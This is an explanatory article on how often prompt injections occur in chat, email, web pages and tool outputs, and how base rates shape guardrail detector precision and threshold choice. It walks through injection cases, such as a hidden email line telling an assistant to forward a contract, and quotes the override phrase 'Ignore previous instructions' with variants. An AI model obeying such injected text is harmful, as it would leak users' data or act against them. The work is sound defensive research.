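# Base rates of malicious inputs across communication channels and the setting of guardrail thresholds

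## Guardrail classifiers, input channels and the terms used to measure them

A guardrail classifier, or detector, is a model that scores text for signs of attack before an AI assistant acts on it. Developers place detectors in front of assistants that run on large language models (LLMs), including chatbots and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools such as a mailbox or a browser. These assistants read a lot of text that their users did not write, and an outsider can hide instructions in any of it. Most of the text is harmless, but the share that contains attacks varies by source and largely determines how often an alarm is correct.

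LLMs are open to such attacks because an application typically joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text into one sequence, and the model has to work out which parts are commands. The US standards institute NIST (2025) compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in which text entered into a web form runs as a database command.

### From score to decision

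A detector reads an input and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The threshold is the cutoff that turns this number into a decision. *RAISED* (2026), a study of how to train agents to withstand injections, runs Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2 on every new response from a tool. A response with a safety score below 0.5 counts as an injection, and a fixed notice replaces all of it, including any harmless parts, before the agent sees it. More commonly, high scores mark suspicious text, and the examples here follow that convention.

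A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of attack only if the score is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the inputs that receive 0.9 are malicious. Scores that are calibrated on one mix of inputs may not be calibrated on another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separately tests ranking, which is whether attacks score higher than harmless prompts, and whether the allow-or-block decisions stay within a limit on false alarms. A detector can pass the ranking test and still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

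Suppose an assistant can search a user's mailbox, read messages and send mail. A stranger emails the user a question about an invoice. The message also has a line below the signature, in white text on a white background, that tells the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The mail filter finds no dangerous link and delivers the message. Nothing happens yet, and the user may never open the message. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the search index in Microsoft 365 picks up hidden text in a message, and Microsoft's assistant Copilot can then draw on that text when it answers a later request.

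Two days later the user asks which messages still need a reply. The assistant searches the mailbox and finds five emails, including the stranger's. The detector scores all of them before their text reaches the LLM. If the stranger's email scores 0.97, the others score below 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5, the application removes the stranger's email and the assistant summarises the other four. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the same logic for the Gemini assistant, which blocks the response if all the items contain malicious instructions, filters it if some do, and allows it unchanged if none do.

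If the email had scored 0.4, its text would have gone to the LLM along with the rest. The LLM might have ignored the hidden line or sent the contract. Microsoft (2025) describes a variant in which the assistant sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. A system can also have a barrier after the detector. In Outlook, for example, Copilot drafts the text, but the user has to approve and send it.

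The detector only flags text, and the application has to act on the flag. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the two usual responses for agents, which are to drop the flagged text or to stop the task and ask a human.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and phishing

Prompt injection is text that tries to make the assistant follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone plants it in content that the assistant reads, like the hidden line in the invoice email. Under NIST's definitions, the attacker in a direct attack is the system's primary user, while the attacker in an indirect one is a third party who controls a resource such as a document or web page, and the user is often the victim.

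A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce, for instance by persuading a chatbot to write something it would normally refuse to. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections because a jailbreak doesn't have to override any application's instructions, and the action an injection asks for may be one that safety training allows. For example, an injection might ask the model to forward a contract, which would be an ordinary request if it came from the right person.

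Sources differ, however, on how "jailbreak" relates to "prompt injection". OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Microsoft used "jailbreak" as a synonym for the direct attack when it announced general availability of its detector Prompt Shields. Jacob and colleagues call a toxic or rule-breaking chat message benign as long as it contains no injection, so a log full of attempted jailbreaks could have a base rate near zero by their definition and a high one by OWASP's.

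A phishing message tries to deceive a person, typically into giving up a password or opening a harmful link, while a prompt injection targets the software that reads the message. One email can do both, and mail filters do not always report them separately. In July 2026, Microsoft began rolling out a mail filter feature that classifies emails with prompt injections as "High Confidence Phish", quarantines them, and adds a label showing that the injection detector caught them. Counting injections in such a system requires using that label, because the phishing total includes both.

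### Who can write to each channel

A channel is a route by which text reaches the assistant. Its exposure depends mainly on who can put words into it.

**User chat** consists of the messages a user enters, and on a public chatbot the user may be anyone. Jacob and colleagues argue that chatbot traffic is nearly always free of injections because people have little reason to attack themselves. Their argument applies to text that users write themselves, but users also paste in text from elsewhere. A Google help page describes attackers who share malicious content with a user, who then refers to it in a prompt without knowing what it contains.

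Anyone who knows an email address can send messages to it without the recipient's consent and at almost no cost. An attacker controls the body of the message and any attachments.

**Web pages.** A site's operator controls nearly everything on it, but job advertisers, marketplace sellers and commenters can often add text too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed injections in a large web crawl and classified them by author. Site operators wrote 80.6% of them, outside contributors of hosted content such as job postings wrote 17.6%, and users who left comments or posts wrote 1.8%.

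**Tool outputs.** A tool output is whatever a program returns when the assistant calls it, such as a calendar entry, a list of transactions or a confirmation that a password has changed. The attacker usually controls only a fragment of the output. Liu lists a calendar description, a review on a booking site, a table cell and an answer on a question-and-answer site. The tool's provider can also write to the channel. Microsoft (2025) warns developers that a tool can change after a user has approved it, and *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) defines indirect injection to cover instructions in tools as well as in data.

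The channels overlap because an agent fetches email and web pages through tools. A useful convention is to classify text by its origin, so that an email returned by a search tool still counts as email, and to reserve "tool outputs" for records and messages that fit no other channel. Whichever convention operators choose, they need to apply it consistently, or they will count the same attack twice.

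### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose 10,000 chat messages arrive, of which 100 are malicious. The detector flags 90 of the malicious messages and 99 of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The base rate, written π, is the share of inputs that are malicious. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are malicious, π is 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags. If it flags 90 of the 100 malicious inputs, the TPR is 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. If it flags 99 of the 9,900 benign inputs, the FPR is 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, which in this example is 90 of 189, or about 48%.

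TPR and FPR are each calculated from one row of the table. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), for example, defines the FPR as the number of blocked benign inputs divided by the number of all benign inputs, so attacks don't affect it. Precision is calculated from a column, which includes both malicious and benign messages, so it depends on the mix of the two. If the same detector is tested on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign messages, it flags 4,500 and 50 of them respectively, and its precision is 98.9%. This is higher than in the table only because the mix has changed. More than half of the alarms in the table are false even though the FPR is 1%, because the FPR measures the share of benign inputs that are flagged rather than the share of alarms that are false.

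The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a classifier's result points to an attack, regardless of the share of inputs that are malicious. It is the probability of a given score for a malicious input divided by the probability of that score for a benign one. The ratio can also be calculated for a flag. If a classifier flags 90% of malicious messages and 1% of benign ones, the ratio is 90, meaning a malicious message is 90 times as likely as a benign one to be flagged.

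The operating point is the pair of TPR and FPR that a threshold produces on a given set of inputs. If higher scores indicate danger, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Other settings change the operating point too. Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings of the prompt for an LLM used as the detector, and the results ranged from a TPR of 11% at an FPR of 1.4% to a TPR of 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. Quoting the 93% alone would mislead a buyer, so researchers often fix the FPR and compare detectors by TPR. Jacob and colleagues report that, at an FPR of 0.1%, their detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark and Meta's earlier Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. Operators do something similar when they set a false-positive budget, the highest FPR or daily number of false alarms that they will accept.

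Each of these rates needs a unit of counting, which may be a window of text, a document, a page, a tool output or a whole task. Liu ran the detector PIGuard on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. It flagged 29.5% of the outputs, but 59.8% of the tasks would have failed, because a task usually involves several outputs and a single flag is enough to stop it. Both figures are correct for their own unit, so a base rate per page can't be combined with an FPR per task.

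### One detector, three channels

A running example will carry the arithmetic from here on. One detector, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, watches three channels:

- user chat, with a base rate of 1% of messages;
- email, with a base rate of 0.1% of messages;
- web pages, with a base rate of about 8 per million pages.

The chat and email rates are made up for illustration. The 1% rate for chat suits a service that counts its users' own attempts to override its instructions. Jacob and colleagues' argument implies that counting only indirect injections would give a much lower rate. The web rate is based on a measurement by Khodayari and colleagues, who found 9,676 pages with confirmed injections among 1.2 billion web addresses. At these rates, ten thousand emails would contain ten attacks, while the same number of web pages would most likely contain none.

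The detector in the example is good by current standards. When Liu set fifteen detectors to an FPR of 1% on AgentDojo's tool outputs, the best caught 82.2% of the injections and the weakest caught under 1%. In a second simulated environment, the best detector caught every injection. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the detector would get more through.

Holding the TPR and FPR constant across channels isolates the effect of the base rate. Statisticians call this label shift, in which the share of malicious inputs changes but the distributions within the malicious and benign classes stay the same. The text itself also differs between real channels. A chat message is often one informal question, a tool output may be a few fields of a database record, and the web holds many hard-benign inputs, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks. Of the 27,860 passages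 in the crawl that matched the phrases Khodayari and colleagues searched for, only 12,075 were injections. Recurring false matches included tutorials, documentation and source code. Attacks also vary, from a blunt command in a page header to a polite sentence in an email, so both the TPR and the FPR may differ between channels.

The harm from each type of error also depends on how the assistant is used. A false alarm in chat blocks a legitimate question, which the user can rephrase, but in an agent it can end a task halfway through. If the assistant can only read, a missed injection may spoil a summary, but if it can also send mail, the injection may make it leak the contract.

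## Base rate and precision: why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

In the running example's chat channel, about 48% of alarms are correct. Email has a tenth as many attacks per message. Out of a million emails, 1,000 are malicious, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign ones, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of email alarms are therefore correct, although the detector has the same TPR and FPR as in chat.

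On web pages, almost every alarm is false. A million pages contain about eight injections. The detector catches seven of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 0.07%, or one true alarm in about 1,380.

### From counts to a formula

The same counting works for any base rate. Out of n inputs, πn are malicious, and the detector flags a share of them equal to the TPR. That gives π·TPR·n true alarms. The other (1 − π)n inputs are benign and produce (1 − π)·FPR·n false alarms. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and n cancels out:

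precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the number of false alarms hardly depends on the base rate. The detector produces roughly 10,000 false alarms per million inputs for both email and web pages. But the number of true alarms shrinks in proportion to π.

Odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds that an input is malicious are the number of malicious inputs divided by the number of benign ones. Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives:

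odds after a flag = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

The first factor is the odds that an input is malicious before the detector runs. The second is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is 90 for this detector in all three channels, so a flag is equally strong evidence in each. A flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, just under even, in chat, from 1:999 to about 1:11 in email, and from about 1:124,000 to about 1:1,380 on web pages. A flagged web page is much more suspicious than an average one, but it is still almost certainly harmless because the starting odds were so low.

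Precision reaches 50% when true and false alarms are equal in number, which requires an FPR of TPR × π/(1 − π).

| Channel | True alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision | FPR needed for 50% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User chat | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.9% |
| Email | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.09% |
| Web pages | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 7 per million |

A detector that met the requirement for web pages would raise one false alarm in about 138,000 harmless pages, so a test on a few thousand pages couldn't show whether the detector met it. For 90% precision, the FPR would have to be one-ninth of that.

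Catching more attacks raises precision much less than lowering the FPR does. If the detector caught every malicious email, precision in that channel would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 15%. At the FPR of 0.1% that Jacob and colleagues used, a flag from their detector has a likelihood ratio of 653. If the same rates held in the email channel, precision would be about 40%. On web pages, about one alarm in 190 would be true.

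### The same problem in intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem long before LLMs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, studied systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He began with the example of a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

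Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also had other duties. He assumed that each day it produced a million log records and had two attempted intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 malicious records per million, which is much closer to the running example's rate for web pages than to its rate for email.

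At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%. At a more realistic TPR of 70%, its precision would be 58%. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the installation had 100,000 events a day, and an FPR of 1 in 100,000 meant about one false alarm a day. An FPR of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and precision would drop to around 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion.

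He concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit what such a system can do. He also argued for comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, because almost any detector looks good when its false alarms are compared with the number of benign events. In published test results, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required, though a few came close to his requirement. He acknowledged that the number of intrusions per day was his own guess, and the required false-positive rate changes roughly in proportion to it.

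The base-rate fallacy persisted in research on machine learning for security. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the fallacy fully present in 10% of them. They counted a poor choice of performance measure separately and found it at least partly present in more than half. They also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and 46% thought it was easy to avoid.

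Their example is a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% that receives one attack for every 100 benign inputs. It raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Its ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds, looks excellent, but it doesn't reflect how rare attacks are because neither rate depends on the mix of inputs.

### Why a balanced test set hides the problem

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be even more misleading. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign inputs, the detector in the running example has an accuracy of 94.5% and a precision of 98.9%. In the email channel, its precision falls to 8%, but its accuracy rises to 99.0% because nearly all emails are benign and the detector classifies 99% of those correctly. A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9% in that channel.

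Researchers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which is high only when both are high. F1 penalises false alarms, but its precision term depends on the share of attacks in the test set. For the same detector, F1 is 0.94 on the balanced set, 0.62 in chat, 0.15 in email and about 0.001 on web pages.

Detectors that score almost the same on a balanced set can also differ greatly in precision when attacks are rare. Suppose a second detector has the same TPR of 90% as the first but an FPR of 0.1% instead of 1%. Its F1 on the balanced set is 0.947, compared with 0.942 for the first. In email, its precision is 47%, compared with 8% for the first.

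In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated how the precision of two language models they had trained as detectors changes with the ratio of benign inputs to injections, keeping each detector's operating point fixed. The detectors, DeBERTa-v3-FT and DistilBERT, had F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.983 on a test set in which 53% of inputs were injections.

| Benign inputs to injections | Precision, DeBERTa-v3-FT | Precision, DistilBERT |
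|---|---:|---:|
| 90:10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99:1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999:1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The odds formula reproduces all three of each detector's values in the table from a single likelihood ratio, about 75 for DeBERTa-v3-FT and about 39 for DistilBERT. At 999:1, F1 would be about 0.13 for DeBERTa-v3-FT and 0.07 for DistilBERT. At the web's base rate, roughly one alarm in 1,650 would be correct for DeBERTa-v3-FT and one in 3,200 for DistilBERT.

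These precision values were calculated from benchmark error rates, and nobody has checked them against live traffic. They hold only if the false positive rate stays the same in deployment. The rate may well be higher, because both detectors flagged a much larger share of harmless prompts about security topics.

Arp and colleagues recommend precision-recall curves for rare attacks. These plot precision against TPR (also called recall), so they reflect false alarms. But Arp and colleagues warn that the curves mislead if the test set contains too many attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) provides an example from prompt injection. Attacks made up 88.2% of its test mixture, and the detectors scored highly on the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because random scores would already produce an area of about 0.88 on that mixture. At an FPR of 1%, the detectors caught between 0.9%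 and 12.5% of attacks. The weakest therefore flagged a slightly smaller share of attacks than of benign inputs, so its alarms at that threshold gave no useful warning.

Readers can calculate a detector's precision at a new base rate from its TPR and FPR, but not from accuracy or F1 alone, because many different pairs of TPR and FPR produce the same score.

### How false alarms add up over windows and tasks

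These calculations all assume that the base rate and the error rates use the same unit. A detector that scores a long document as a whole can miss a short injection, so some detectors score the text in pieces. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, built one called DeFuse, which looks for injections that take effect only after a later event. It scores 15-word windows, starting a new one every five words, and gives the document the highest window score, so one window above the threshold flags the whole document.

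Suppose the detector flags a harmless window with probability p. It leaves that window alone with probability 1 − p. If the windows are independent, it leaves all N windows of a harmless document alone with probability (1 − p)^N. The FPR for the document is therefore:

document FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Szczepaniak and colleagues calculate that a detector with a false positive rate of 1% per window would flag 98% of harmless 2,000-word documents, each of which contains 402 windows.

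An operator can also start from the document FPR they want, α, and solve for the rate per window:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For small α, this is close to α/N. To flag only 1% of harmless documents with 402 windows, the detector can flag no more than about 25 harmless windows in a million. To reach 50% precision on web pages of that length, it would need to flag only about 18 harmless windows in a billion.

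The independence assumption is doubtful. Neighbouring windows share 10 of their 15 words, so if one triggers a false alarm, the next often will too. Some documents, such as security manuals, may also contain many suspicious-looking passages while most contain none. If false alarms cluster, fewer documents contain at least one, and the formula overstates the document FPR.

The formula can be checked against measurements by Szczepaniak and colleagues, who cut 500 harmless documents of each length from a collection of emails and ran DeFuse on them with a threshold of 0.5. The last column below applies the formula with an FPR of 2% per window, a value chosen here to fit their results.

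| Words | Windows | Harmless documents flagged | Formula at 2% per window |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

(The 2,000-word document in the earlier calculation has four more windows because it includes an added injection.)

The formula fits well from 100 words upwards, so clustering had little effect in this test, possibly because all the documents came from one pool of emails. The fit would probably be worse on a channel where a few documents contain most of the suspicious passages, and measuring the FPR directly on whole documents of realistic length is safer there.

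At 2,000 words, this threshold flags every harmless document and nearly every malicious one. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then about 1, and precision is no higher than the base rate. The threshold was too low for long documents, but DeFuse's scores still separated the two groups. A randomly chosen malicious document of this length scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time.

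The false positive rate also missed its target when Szczepaniak and colleagues chose a threshold on one set of emails, aiming for 5%, and applied it to other sources. On texts cut to 100 words, DeFuse flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of harmless documents. On full-length texts, it flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports. The reports averaged 1,335 windows each, compared with 38 for the emails.

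The base rate also changes with the unit. If one document in 1,000 is malicious, each document has 100 windows, and an injection covers five of them, only one window in 20,000 is malicious. An operator who combines the document's base rate with the window's FPR would considerably overestimate precision.

False alarms also add up over an agent's task. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of combined defenses had an FPR of 5.7% on harmless retrieved text, or about one retrieval in 18. If a task involves ten such retrievals and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 44%.

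### When low precision does little harm

Some operators can tolerate low precision because a false alarm does them very little harm. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* takes this view, calling its 5.7% FPR an acceptable trade-off for most applications. In the email channel, that FPR would keep precision below 2% even if the defenses caught every attack. But the system also checks the model's response, which lets it recover from some excessive filtering, and it retained 94.3% of its performance on ordinary tasks.

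The argument is sound when the response to an alarm is automatic, uses few resources and is easy to reverse. Suppose a flag only triggers a slower second check, and the application passes the text on if that check finds nothing. In the email channel, the operator runs about 11 unnecessary checks for each attack that the first detector catches, which is well worth it if the attack would have leaked a contract. On web pages, the operator runs about 1,380 for each attack caught, which may still be manageable because only 1% of pages get the second check.

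The case for tolerating false alarms is much weaker when a person has to read them. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms even if there were few enough to investigate each one. In that case, false alarms would not only take a few minutes each to investigate but also lead the officer to dismiss real attacks later.

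Automatic blocking also prevents the model from correcting the detector's mistakes, because, as Shire and Kim point out, the blocked text never reaches the model. On a million web pages, the detector in the running example would withhold about 10,000 harmless pages to stop seven injections.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for intrusion detection. Acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to both.

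Even if false alarms do no harm, the number of alarms is a poor measure of the number of attacks. The detector flags 1.09% of emails and 1.00% of web pages, but the share of malicious inputs is more than a hundred times higher in email than in web pages. An operator who mistook the flag rates for attack rates would think the two channels were about equally dangerous.

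## How often malicious inputs occur in web pages, email, chat and tool outputs

Measuring a base rate requires a definition of an attack, a count of attacks, and the number of inputs searched. Researchers have done this on a large scale for web pages. Email filtering companies publish huge counts, but most of these concern attacks on people. There is much less evidence for chat and tool outputs.

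### What counts as an attack

The number of attacks counted in a set of web pages depends on the definition of an attack. For example, a crawler might save four pages with hidden text addressed to AI systems. The first contains a joke instruction to change tone, the second a request to recommend the owner's shop over competitors, the third a ban on AI systems reusing the owner's biography, and the fourth a request for any secrets the AI holds. All four are attacks if the definition covers any attempt to make an assistant follow instructions its user never gave, but a narrower definition could include as few as one.

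Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) sorts the injections it found on the public web into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-ranking prompts, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious prompts. It uses "malicious" only for data theft and destruction, such as commands to delete the user's files. The distinction isn't always clear. One site trying to deter AI agents tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, which could waste a lot of an operator's resources.

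Khodayari and colleagues used a broader definition, counting any text that works as an instruction to an automated system but excluding text that only quotes or describes such an instruction. They labelled each injection by its objective and gave some more than one label.

Those labels cover the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 2,046 pages from two other sources that can't be used to calculate a rate. Because the counts include all three sources, dividing them by the 1.2 billion addresses in the crawl gives an upper limit on the rate for each objective.

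| Objective of the injection | Pages, all sources | Rate per million crawled pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any objective | 11,722 (9,676 in the crawl) | 8.1 |
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 7,311 | at most 6.1 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 3,358 | at most 2.8 |
| Find out whether the reader is an AI | 2,356 | at most 2.0 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 1,460 | at most 1.2 |
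| Manipulate reputation or rankings | 1,257 | at most 1.0 |
| Run database or system commands (also included under "disrupt") | 141 | at most 0.12 |
| Steal data | 10 | at most 0.008 |

Google's "malicious" category corresponds roughly to the last two rows, which add up to at most 151 pages, or about one crawled page in 8 million. The rate for all injections is more than sixty times higher. With the detector from the running example, about one web alarm in 1,380 is correct if every injection counts, but at best about one in 88,000 is correct if only theft and destructive commands count.

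The right definition depends on what the guardrail is for. Most of the disruptive prompts tell the AI to produce random numbers or other nonsense, and many probably come from site owners who are tired of scrapers, so the narrow definition is better for estimating how much crime there is. But these prompts can still prevent a user from getting the summary they asked for, so the wide definition suits a guardrail that protects the user's task.

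The test set has to use whichever definition the operator picks. Under the narrow definition, more than 9,500 of the crawl's injected pages count as harmless even though they look exactly like attacks, so flagging them is a false alarm. These extra false alarms would add little to the 12 million others that an FPR of 1% would produce on a crawl of this size, but they could double the total for a detector with an FPR of a few pages per million.

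All these rates count attempts, whether or not they would work. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise a page, using 100 distinct injections and four ways of presenting the page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and 0.2% on the server's raw response. The last two figures understate how often models follow injections, because 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw ones ended in errors, largely from input that was too long for the model.

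Multiplying 8 per million by 3.9% would not give a reliable rate of successful attacks, because the experiment gave every distinct prompt equal weight, while on the web a few prompts appear on most of the affected pages. An agent with tools may also respond differently from a model that only writes a summary.

### Web pages: the Common Crawl study

Khodayari and colleagues searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.com), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They searched for fixed phrases because running a machine-learning detector on that much text would have cost too much.

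They collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, then varied the wording to produce a final list of 3,963 phrases. For example, they varied "Ignore previous instructions" by changing "previous" to "all previous" or "instructions" to "commands".

The search returned 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. Two reviewers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surroundings and position, and inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches usually looked like. They then opened representative pages in a browser and decided the remaining cases individually. The team cross-checked 200 entries from each reviewer for consistency.

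The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. This gives the following rates:

- 9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million pages, or one page in about 124,000
- 285 / 24.8 million ≈ 1.1 per 100,000 hosts

Only 43% of the phrase matches were real. The figure is 48% when counted by page and 29% when counted by host, so an operator who blocked every host with a match would have wrongly blocked 71% of them.

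The phrases matched about 10,700 harmless pages, even though their FPR was only 9 per million. Jacob and colleagues tested their detector at an FPR of 0.1%, more than a hundred times higher. The phrase search's FPR is close to the 7 per million that the running example's detector would need for 50% precision on web pages, and its precision per page is indeed about half.

#### What the search missed

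The phrase search had this low FPR because it flagged only phrases on its list, and nobody knows how many injections it missed. An injection such as "please include the customer's order history in your reply" contains none of the stock phrases about ignoring instructions. The search could also miss injections in other languages, disguised spellings and new wordings, and it didn't look at text inside images. A site can show an injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to ordinary crawlers. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections.

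The count may also include some false positives. The team accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display, without reviewing it, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. These matches account for at least 5,408 of the crawl's 12,075 injections, or 45%. A few may be leftover tests or copied configurations, but they are unlikely to outweigh the omissions.

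The two other sources, Censys and Shodan, are search services that scan servers connected to the internet. They helped the team find more kinds of injection, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because the team searched only for pages that matched a phrase and has no count of the pages that didn't. Of the 3,346 results, 99% were real injections. Adding the hosts from these services to those from the crawl would raise the host rate from 1.1 to 8.2 per 100,000, but the increase would come entirely from how the team collected the data.

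#### A few sites account for many pages

The 9,676 pages are far from independent observations, so the page rate is less accurate than the margin of about 2% that independence would give. An affected host has 34 injected pages on average, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections across all three sources. One template, which tells the AI to write a story on some topic, appears on 1,463 pages from just two hosts, or about one in eight of all the affected pages. The rate would be noticeably different if the crawler had skipped a handful of sites.

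The page rate also combines injections by people with very different motives. Site operators' injections appear on about 6.2 pages per million, those by outside contributors, such as people who post job adverts, on 1.7, and those by commenters on 0.1. The last two figures are the better starting point for anyone worried about strangers who slip text into otherwise trustworthy sites. However, they are averages over the whole crawl. The contributors' 2,058 pages are on only 25 hosts, so an agent that screens job adverts on one of those hosts may face a far higher rate.

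#### Why a crawl differs from what an agent reads

An assistant that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter one of these injections about every four months. In practice, assistants don't choose pages at random, and the rate varies by site. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and a sharp increase beyond rank 100,000. Rates were raised for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, even on some popular sites, and comparatively low for banking and air travel. An agent that shops could therefore face a different base rate from one that books flights.

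Common Crawl also leaves out much of what people read, including most social media, because it skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling. Customer-support agents often work on private pages that public crawlers can't reach.

The rate also depends on the software that fetches pages. Many fetching tools can discard the headers before the text reaches the model, which would block at least 45% of the crawl's injections. If affected pages divide in the same proportion as injections, the rate falls from 8 to about 4.5 per million. Removing comments and metadata as well would lower it further. Operators can check this for their own system by looking at the text the model receives.

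#### Change over time

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with archived copies, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. Many injections are therefore long-lived, but these figures can't show how common injections were a year earlier, because the sample excluded pages whose owners had since removed them.

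When the team reloaded pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections they had found in ordinary page elements were gone. Some job adverts had expired and some forms had changed, but some sites might also have hidden their injections from an automated browser.

Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots and reported a 32% rise in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Like Khodayari and colleagues, they found that most matches from a simple phrase search are harmless, including research papers and security articles.

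Google gives no absolute rate, so the 32% rise can't be converted into a number of pages. It also doesn't mean that web injections as a whole rose by a third. If the malicious category were as small as the last two rows of the earlier table suggest, a 32% rise would add at most 0.04 pages per million. The figure also compares just two snapshots, and the set of pages in the archive changes between snapshots.

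The attacks were mostly crude. Google's researchers attributed most of them to individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks, and saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but thought that templates shared across domains suggested organised tooling. Shared templates could also come from people copying popular prompts from one another, and the heavy reuse in the Common Crawl data fits both explanations.

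### Email: plenty of phishing counts, few injection counts

Published figures for unwanted or malicious email range from under 2% to almost half, mainly because they count different things. According to the security company Kaspersky, as reported by IT-Online, 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 was spam. Spam includes scams, phishing and malware, but also a lot of unwanted advertising, so this figure greatly overstates the rate of attacks.

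Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, classified an average of 5.6% of the emails it analysed in 2025 as malicious. Deceptive links, the most common threat, appeared in 52% of the malicious messages.

Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion email phishing threats between April and June 2026, according to its *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). In its annual Digital Defence Report, Microsoft (2025) said it screens an average of 5 billion emails a day, which would be 455 billion in a quarter. Phishing would then account for about 1.7% of the emails screened. This is a rough estimate, because the two numbers come from different years and may not cover the same services.

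#### Why a flag rate is not a base rate

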